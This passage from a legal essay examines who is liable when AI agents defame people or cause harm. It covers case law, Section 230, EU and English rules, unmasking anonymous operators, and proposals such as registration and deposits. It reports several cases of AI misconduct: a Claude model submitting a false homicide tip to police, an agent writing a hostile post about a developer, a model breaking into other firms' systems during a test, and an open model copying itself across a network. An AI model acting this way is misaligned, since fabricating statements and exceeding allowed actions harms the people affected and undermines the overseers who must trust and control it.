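- Walters had not shown fault. The judge refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself, since that would amount to strict liability. The judge also considered Walters a public figure, and he had no evidence of actual malice.
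- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and Riehl never published the claim.

The ruling on fault would help a developer whose model ran inside an agent, but the other two reasons might not. A person using ChatGPT can see the warning on OpenAI's website, but someone reading the agent's post on a forum doesn't see it and may well believe the post. *Walters* is also one trial court's decision, which other courts need not follow.

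Later claimants have tried to avoid these weaknesses. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. He said he had warned the company months earlier and the false statements continued, which is much better evidence of fault than Walters had. Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on the argument. Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false statements from its models, and Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because an AI search summary wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says it lost customers as a result, which is the kind of loss Walters could not show. These cases concern a company's own AI answering its users, so even a clear ruling would not settle how to divide blame between a developer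 and the operator of an agent.

Defamation is a small part of the litigation against developers. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases, many of them over bad advice or, as in *Garcia*, suicide. Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks most claims over what a model says should fail. His main precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A developer cannot review every output in advance, so Tone expects a company facing broad liability to block whole subjects.

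That is a serious concern for medical or legal questions, but *Winter* fits defamation poorly. The mushroom hunters chose to trust the book, and Tone's argument relies on readers judging for themselves. The surgeon had not read WardWatch's post before it hurt him, and his own judgement could not have protected him from other people believing it. A developer might still respond to liability by making its models refuse to discuss named people, which would make the models useless for much journalism.

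Tone accepts that ordinary tort law may apply to what an agent does, as opposed to what it says, and gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke into other companies' systems during a test. But many of an agent's acts are also speech. For example, submitting a form is an action, but the harm may come entirely from the words in it.

The European Union has taken a stricter approach to defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants don't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not damage to reputation, so the surgeon would have to rely on national defamation law.

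### The platform

In the United States, the surgeon would almost certainly lose a claim against the forum. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". Courts have applied it even to services that knew about a defamatory post and left it up. The same protection covers a post written by an agent, as long as the forum did not write it.

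The protection depends on who created the words. The Act defines a content provider as any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing them. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that the site was partly responsible for answers it required users to give about their sex and sexual orientation, but not responsible for what they wrote in an open comment box.

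A platform that supplies the agent looks much more like an author. If a forum's own agent summarises a thread and changes "the surgeon was cleared" to "the surgeon was convicted", no user supplied that falsehood. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI which generates new content would fall outside Section 230, although his remark was not a ruling. Liability is less clear when an agent such as Muse posts for a user on one of Meta's networks. Meta would have a fair defence if the user dictated the accusation that a surgeon was drunk and Muse only corrected the spelling, but a poor one if the user asked for "something about the hospital" and Muse made up the accusation.

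Section 230 also protects users, so the nurse might argue that the words came from the developer's model and not from her. That argument should usually fail, because she chose the subject, the sources and the instructions, which probably makes her partly responsible for the words. An operator who gave an agent almost no direction would have a better argument, though it would be strange if the least careful operators got the most protection.

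European law gives the forum less protection once someone complains. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a service that stores users' posts is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, or that it removes quickly after finding out. A complaint counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful service to see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The surgeon's complaint might not meet that test, because the forum can't easily tell whether he was drunk. The Act doesn't require the forum to monitor everything that agents post.

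The exemption does not apply when the user who posted the content was acting under the service's authority or control. A platform that runs its own agent would therefore find it hard to claim that it was merely a host. A Hamburg court reached a similar result in September 2025, when it ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact's funding. Grok had posted the claim from its own account on X, and the court attributed the claim to xAI. The order was preliminary and did not depend on anyone at xAI having read the post.

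### The Philadelphia tip

In July 2026, Anthropic was both the developer and the operator of an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the incident among several cases from the company's own testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", one of which described an unsolved murder and included a police form for tips.

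Late on 18 July, Claude submitted a form saying that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page gave no description of the killer. Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached the police. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them on 7 October, but Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

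The tip was not defamation, because it identified nobody. If Claude had named a neighbour and detectives had questioned him, he could have pointed to a false statement, publication and harm, and the dispute would again have been about fault. Many states protect people who report suspicions to the police in good faith, but it is hard to say what good faith would mean for Claude.

The crime of making a false report fits more closely. The version of Pennsylvania's statute in Justia's *False reports to law enforcement authorities* (2017) covers anyone who pretends to give the police information about an offence "when he knows he has no information". It would clearly cover a person who typed Claude's message as a prank. But the statute requires knowledge, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the message when Claude sent it. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's view that Claude "appears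 to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone.

A court could fill that gap by presuming that Claude intended the police to think a witness had written to them, because that was the foreseeable result. That might be reasonable in a claim for compensation. Convicting a company of a crime that requires knowledge, when its staff had only been careless, would be a much bigger step.

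Negligence describes the incident better. Anthropic sent a model to randomly chosen live pages, some of which were bound to have forms that real people read, and its instructions did not cover those forms. It then took ten weeks to notice the incident. In its favour, it had set limits, and a spam tip did little damage. The lack of damage would probably defeat a lawsuit, because a negligence claim requires some loss and the city would struggle to show any beyond staff time. Anthropic itself imposed the main consequences. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built tools that blocked the same behaviour in testing.

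If a hobbyist had given Claude the same task, the hobbyist could have blamed Anthropic's training for the invented witness, and Anthropic could have blamed the hobbyist for not prohibiting Claude from submitting forms. Here Anthropic was responsible for both the training and the instructions, so it had nobody else to blame. But the police could not have identified Anthropic from the tip, because Claude had left the name and contact fields blank. The department did not know about the message until Anthropic told it.

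## Who is liable when the operator is unknown

MJ Rathbun's operator wrote to Scott Shambaugh without giving a name. Shambaugh had some clues to the person's location and demographic, but he said on The Shamblog that he would not share them because he saw no use in a witch hunt. If he had wanted to sue, he would have had nobody to serve. A person in his position can ask a court to help identify the operator, try to get the post removed without identifying the operator, or look for a person or company that can be sued and is legally responsible for the post.

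The surgeon in the WardWatch example could find the nurse because an identity holder had her name in escrow. Suppose instead that the nurse had opened the account with a throwaway email address and told nobody.

### Suing an unnamed defendant

American courts let people sue an unknown defendant as "John Doe" and then find out who it is through the court. The surgeon would file a claim against whoever controls the WardWatch account. He would then ask the judge to let him send subpoenas, which are legal demands for records, before the case properly begins. The companies that receive them would only be witnesses, so they could not refuse by citing Section 230, which protects them from liability for users' posts.

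He has to describe the defendant carefully. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does* (2013), the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, quotes an older requirement that the defendant be "a real person or entity" who can be sued, so a claim against WardWatch itself would fail. The Maryland Court of Appeals once reversed an order to identify forum users because the claimant had not sued the right ones. He could easily make the same mistake with an operator who runs thirty accounts.

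The Delaware Supreme Court's *John Doe No. 1 v. Cahill* (2005) shows how a search usually goes. Someone using the name "Proud Citizen" wrote on a newspaper's blog that Patrick Cahill, a town councilman, was paranoid and showed "an obvious mental deterioration". Cahill and his wife got the poster's IP address from the blog's owner. The address belonged to Comcast, an internet provider that could identify the customer using it at the time. A court ordered Comcast to name the customer. Before doing so, Comcast notified the customer, as federal law requires, and the customer, still anonymous, asked the court to block the disclosure.

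An agent leaves records with more companies than a person typing at home does:

| Company | What it may know | What can defeat the search |
|---|---|---|
| Forum or code host | The account's email and IP addresses | A throwaway email address and a VPN, which hides the user's own IP address |
| Internet provider | Which customer used an IP address | Deleted records |
| Server company | Who pays for the machine | An agent that runs on a home computer |
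| Model provider | Who pays for the model | An open model that the operator downloaded |

Rathbun's operator used models from several providers, so each may have a payment record. One record could be enough to find the operator, but it is hard to know which providers to ask. The surgeon could demand that every large provider search its logs for the sentence about him, but a judge might refuse to let him search other customers' data, and the logs may no longer exist. Federal law also generally stops email and hosting companies from giving private litigants the contents of customers' messages, though not account records. It is unclear how far that rule covers prompts.

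If the operator runs an open model on a home computer, no server company or model provider has records that could identify them. The forum would still have the operator's home IP address, so the operator would be about as easy to find as Cahill's critic. But using a VPN takes no special skill, and if the VPN keeps no records, the forum would have only the VPN's address and the VPN company could not identify the operator.

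Even a successful trace may identify only a household. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to unmask the anonymous poster "Proud Citizen", but according to the Digital Media Law Project, the Cahills later traced the IP address to the home of the town's mayor, whom the posts had praised. He said his step-daughter had written them, and the case settled in 2006. If an agent had written the posts, the mayor's family might not have known who set it up, or whether an intruder had installed it.

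### What a court requires before it names someone

Because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech, judges don't unmask people on request. The best-known test comes from *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3*, a decision of the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division (2001). Someone calling themselves "xxplrr" had posted on a Yahoo message board that the software company Dendrite was changing its accounting to boost its earnings, and that its president was trying and failing to sell it. Before a court orders disclosure under this test:

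1. The claimant must try to notify the poster, including on the board where the post appeared, and allow time for an objection.
2. The claimant must quote the exact statements at issue.
3. The claimant must produce enough evidence on each element of the claim to win if nobody answered it.
4. The judge must weigh the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

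Dendrite failed because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

In *Cahill*, the trial judge required little more than a claim made in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was too easy to meet, because a claimant could sue just to learn a critic's name, then drop the case and take revenge. It required enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which judges dismiss claims that don't justify a trial. The court kept the duty to notify the poster but dropped the final weighing, because it thought the evidence requirement already balanced the two sides' interests. Cahill lost because a reasonable reader would have taken the comments as opinion.

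Cahill was a public figure, so at trial he would have had to prove actual malice, but the court did not require evidence of it before unmasking the speaker, because a claimant can hardly show what an unknown person believed. The same reasoning should excuse the surgeon from proving at this stage that WardWatch's operator was careless, since he can't know whether anyone supervised WardWatch. A judge who applied *Dendrite*'s third step literally might still demand that proof.

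Otherwise, the surgeon has a good case for disclosure. He can swear that he was sober and get statements from colleagues who were in the operating theatre. Shambaugh would have had a harder time, because much of Rathbun's post speculated about his motives. The Delaware court also thought reasonable readers don't rely on blogs for facts. That generalisation was doubtful even in 2005, and it applies poorly to an agent that publishes hospital staffing figures.

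### Whether agents should get a weaker test

One could argue that these tests should be easier to meet when an agent wrote the post. They exist so that people won't keep quiet for fear of exposure, and an agent has no such fear. If the operator neither wrote nor read the post, it may not be the operator's speech.

*Warren Hospital*, in which the court relaxed the test because of how the messages were sent, offers some support. Hackers had broken into a hospital's email system and sent all its employees messages that compared one person to Hitler and accused others of sexual misconduct. The judges likened this to breaking in and spray-painting the walls. They required only that the defamation claim survive a motion to dismiss, which means that the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim.

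But running an agent is legal, unlike hacking. Disclosure would also expose a human even if an agent wrote the posts. The nurse could lose her job over WardWatch's accurate posts even if she had written none of them. And at this stage the judge, like Shambaugh, can't be sure how much a person was involved. If calling the author an agent made unmasking easier, any company trying to identify a critic would make that claim, and the critic might have to give up some anonymity to refute it.

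It would be safer to keep the evidence requirement and consider the operator's role at *Dendrite*'s fourth step. A judge could invite the operator to file an anonymous statement through a lawyer, saying whether they wrote, approved or read the post. If the operator had no part in it, their speech interest would weigh less against the surgeon's claim. If they adopted the post as their own speech, that interest would get full weight, but they would also have admitted responsibility for the words.

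A notice sent as a forum message might reach only the agent, WardWatch, which could argue with it or fail to pass it on to the operator. The judge could ask the forum to freeze the account until a person replies, since an operator who ignores messages may still notice that the agent has stopped.

### Removing the post without finding anyone

The surgeon may want the accusation removed more than he wants damages. In the United States, removal mostly depends on the forum's goodwill, and even a court judgment against the author may not be enough to secure it. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment against someone who had posted critical reviews on Yelp, but the California Supreme Court held that the trial court could not order Yelp to remove them.

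American law requires removal in some areas. Copyright owners can send takedown notices, and since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither would help with a false story about drinking. The Delaware Supreme Court suggested that people answer online attacks on the same site, as Cahill apparently had. Shambaugh spent hours on his reply, and nobody could keep replying that way to an agent that publishes ten new accusations a night.

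Under Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, every service that hosts users' content, however small, must let people report material they consider illegal. The surgeon would have to say where the post is and explain why it is unlawful. The forum would then have to make a timely, careful and objective decision and tell him the result. This process, called notice-and-action, works even if nobody knows who the operator is. But the forum doesn't have to accept his word, and a hospital inquiry that cleared him would be more persuasive than his denial alone.

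European courts can also order a host to remove a post. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed such orders to cover later posts with equivalent content, as long as the host doesn't have to make its own legal assessment. Such an order would help if WardWatch repeated the accusation in slightly different words, but not much if the agent switched to hinting that colleagues worried about the surgeon's evenings.

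Notice-and-action can also lead forums to remove accurate posts. If the hospital reports WardWatch's staffing figures as defamatory, the forum gains little by keeping them up and risks losing its protection from liability if they do turn out to be defamatory. The nurse can challenge a removal, but each challenge takes time and might reveal her identity. Agents could make this worse by sending plausible complaints about every critical post on a site.

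### A defence that depends on identifying the poster

English law links the removal of a post to whether its poster can be identified. Section 5 of the *Defamation Act 2013* (2013) gives a website a defence if it did not post the statement itself. The defence fails if the claimant could not identify the poster, complained to the site, and did not get the response that the regulations require. A claimant can "identify" someone only with enough information to sue them, so the name WardWatch would not be enough.

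The government's guidance, *Complaints about defamatory material posted on websites* (2014), explains what has to happen for a site to keep the defence:

1. The surgeon sends a notice that says where the post is, what is wrong with it, and that he doesn't have enough information to sue the poster.
2. The site contacts the poster within 48 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays. If it has no private way to do so, it removes the post within that time.
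3. The poster has until midnight at the end of the fifth day after that to reply. To keep the post up, they must give the site their full name and postal address and say whether it may pass them on.
4. If the poster doesn't reply, leaves out any of this or gives an obviously false name, the site removes the post within 48 hours.
5. If the poster gives the details but won't let the site share them, the post stays up and the surgeon can ask a court to order their release.

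This procedure suits agents whose operators aren't paying attention, because a post is removed if its operator doesn't respond. It also protects someone like the nurse, who could keep an accurate post up without giving her name to the hospital.

It works less well if the agent answers the site's email. Rathbun's operator had told it to deal with messages itself, and an agent with similar instructions might invent a name and address. The site doesn't have to check them unless they are obviously false. A reader of The Shamblog traced Rathbun's profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who died in 1943. If the agent had given her name, few moderators would have recognised it, and the surgeon would have gone to court to get a useless address. Sites could prevent this by asking for proof that a person sent the reply.

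An operator can also use many accounts to avoid the rule on repeat posts. To keep the defence, a site that has already removed the same accusation twice must remove any further repeat within 48 hours of a complaint, without consulting the poster. This applies only to the same poster on the same website, so if each new account looks like a new poster, the surgeon has to start again every time.

A site that ignores the section 5 procedure loses only that defence, and Inforrm's Blog (2013) points out that the Act left older defences for hosts in place. Section 10 generally bars claims against anyone who was not the author, editor or publisher unless suing one of those is not reasonably practicable, so a website is more exposed when the operator can't be found. The explanatory notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* (2013) say that a site can also lose the section 5 defence if it acted with malice,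 for example by inciting the post. That might cover a forum that encouraged agents to attack people.

### Immunity in exchange for traceability

American legislators could let a platform keep its immunity for an agent's posts only if it can trace the agent's operator. One version would require the platform to identify every operator in advance. That would put many names in a database for the sake of a few disputes, and a volunteer-run forum might ban agents rather than identify their operators. Operators could also evade the requirement, like any rule that applies only to agents, by passing their agents off as people.

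A version closer to section 5 would apply only after a complaint. The platform would keep its immunity if a traceable person took responsibility for the post or, failing that, if it removed the post. A forum with 10,000 accounts and twenty serious complaints a year would have to deal with twenty people instead of 10,000. Identity escrow could let those people respond without giving the forum their names.

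Under this rule, platforms would remove some true posts because the agent's operator was ill, on holiday or too frightened to reply. Hiding a post while the platform waits for an answer would do less damage than deleting it. The rule could also require complainants to swear that the statement is false, which would deter at least some companies from complaining about figures they merely dislike.

### Registration, deposits and insurance

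*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering agents to an identified person or company, as countries do with vehicles and ships. Registration can't prevent every harm, but it identifies someone to hold responsible afterwards. The proposal relies on protocols developed by one company, Nooriam, though a government could run the register.

Vehicle registration works partly because cars are expensive to copy, need public roads and carry visible number plates. An operator can copy an agent in seconds, and an unregistered agent can look like any other user. The paper proposes that websites and businesses refuse unregistered agents, which would have fewer places to go as more sites and businesses joined. That could work for payments, since a thief needs a bank or a shop to cooperate, but it is less likely to stop defamation, because a defamatory post needs only one forum that doesn't check registration.

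Open-source software makes this harder. The volunteers who publish an agent program can include a registration step, but anyone can delete it from their own copy. Making the volunteers liable for those copies might persuade them to stop publishing, but the software already in circulation would remain there. Some agents might also spread by themselves. The paper cites Anthropic tests in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials, although the testers had made breaking in trivial.

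Motoring law also provides for drivers nobody can find. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates their victims. AI companies and large platforms could pay into a similar fund for people defamed by untraceable agents. Careful users would bear some of the cost through higher prices, as insured drivers do. The fund would also have to guard against fraud, because people could have their own agents defame them and then claim compensation. Even after a payout, the surgeon's patients might still believe the false accusation.

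In Roman law, an owner could give a slave a separate fund to do business with, called a *peculium*, which limited what the owner could lose. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version, in which an AI agent might need registered capital or insurance before it could operate. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration, the highest of which includes a bond that could pay for harm.

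The right deposit is hard to set. A thousand dollars wouldn't cover much of the surgeon's loss, while $100,000 would exclude nearly every hobbyist. Insurance spreads the cost, but an insurer can't easily set a premium for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, and it would probably want to know who the operator is.

A small refundable deposit might work better against people who open many accounts. A commenter on The Shamblog suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin to submit code. An operator with three hundred accounts would then need $30,000. Another commenter wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from somebody. $100 is also a lot for some honest operators, so a platform could waive the deposit for one agent per person.

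### Stopping the agent

A court or regulator could also order companies to stop an agent when nobody can find its operator. The forum could freeze the account, the server company could pause the machine, and the model provider could cut off access, all without knowing the operator's real name. But Rathbun's operator could have moved to another model within minutes, and no company can switch off an open model running on somebody's home computer. In that case, only the sites where the agent posts can do much to stop it.

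The duty should be narrow, because the server running the agent may also run a clinic's booking system. Pausing only the agent, after a court order or clear evidence of serious harm, would avoid most of the damage that shutting down the whole server could cause. The company should first save a copy of the agent's files and logs, because deleting everything would destroy the surgeon's best evidence of what the operator did.

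*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) uses property law to decide who should take control of an untraceable AI system. If the system is on servers that only one firm uses, Fagan would generally make that firm the owner, much as a landowner may own the bees that nest on their land. He would not make a large cloud company the owner merely because the system ended up on its servers. Such a system is more like a roaming wild animal, which belongs to whoever captures it. He would give the cloud company control of a malicious system only if the company could easily isolate or delete it.

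Few people would want to capture an agent that libels surgeons, so Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay bounties. Breaking into a cloud account is generally a crime, and he accepts that the law would have to change. Changing it would endanger speech, because a bounty hunter could break into a whistleblower's agent and expose its owner. A new owner shouldn't be liable for an agent's old posts, or nobody would come forward. The original operator should remain liable for those posts if found later.

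The rules on straying farm animals are a better model for platforms. In England and Wales, a landowner who finds someone's cow in a field may detain it, but must tell the police and the owner, if known, within 48 hours. After 14 days the landowner can sell it and recover the cost of the damage. A forum could freeze an agent's account, try to notify the operator, and close the account if nobody claims it within a fixed period. The forum would have nothing worth selling, though, and another copy of the agent might already be running elsewhere.

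### Claims against a thing

Leibo and colleagues compare an ownerless agent to a ship that a court can seize, and describe the seizure as treating the ship as a kind of person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) disagrees, arguing that claims against casks of wine, for example, let a court decide who should have the wine when the owner was unknown, and never meant that the casks were responsible for anything. If that is right, courts could use the same method for an agent's property without making the agent a legal person.

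Even if a court can reach an agent's property, it may not be worth seizing. A ship is valuable and can't copy itself, while Rathbun had only some accounts, a blog and a text file. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun within two hours of the story going viral, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were probably behind it. A court that seized it as the agent's property might have taken the wrong person's money.

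A claim against the post itself might be more useful. American trademark law lets a company sue an internet domain name when it can't find the owner, and the court can cancel the name or transfer it. A legislature could create a similar procedure in which a judge decides whether an unclaimed post is false and defamatory and, if so, orders its removal. The procedure would require a change to Section 230 and would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

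However, there might be nobody to defend the post. Some American claimants have obtained removal orders by suing fake defendants who quickly admitted the claims. A court could appoint a lawyer to argue for the missing operator, but someone would have to pay the lawyer.

### Abandoned agents

Suppose a student builds an agent that summarises local court cases for a town forum, then graduates and forgets about it. A year later the court redesigns its website, and the agent starts confusing witnesses with defendants, though its instructions haven't changed. Leibo and colleagues warn that unsupervised systems can become harmful in this way when the world around them changes.

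Most abandoned agents will probably stop when the payment card that funds them expires. Agents that earn their own money, use free services, or run on a computer that stays on may continue. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor doesn't solve this by itself, because the sponsor can die or lose interest after registering the agent.

Platforms could require the operator to confirm every month or so that they are still in charge, and pause the agent if they don't. The confirmation would need a step the agent can't complete alone, such as using a personhood credential. Otherwise, the student's agent might keep renewing its own permission. Leibo and colleagues also worry that an agent could copy itself and get new credentials after a penalty, like the owners of a bankrupt company who start again under another name. A platform would therefore also need to check the sponsor of each new account.

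Abandoning an agent shouldn't end the operator's liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that if liability depends on an operator's control, operators can reduce their liability by controlling their agents less. An operator who abandons a running agent has given up all control. If the student later turns up, the witnesses should be able to argue that leaving the agent running was careless. If the student has died, the witnesses may have a claim against the estate, but the forum can still pause the agent and correct the summaries that same day.
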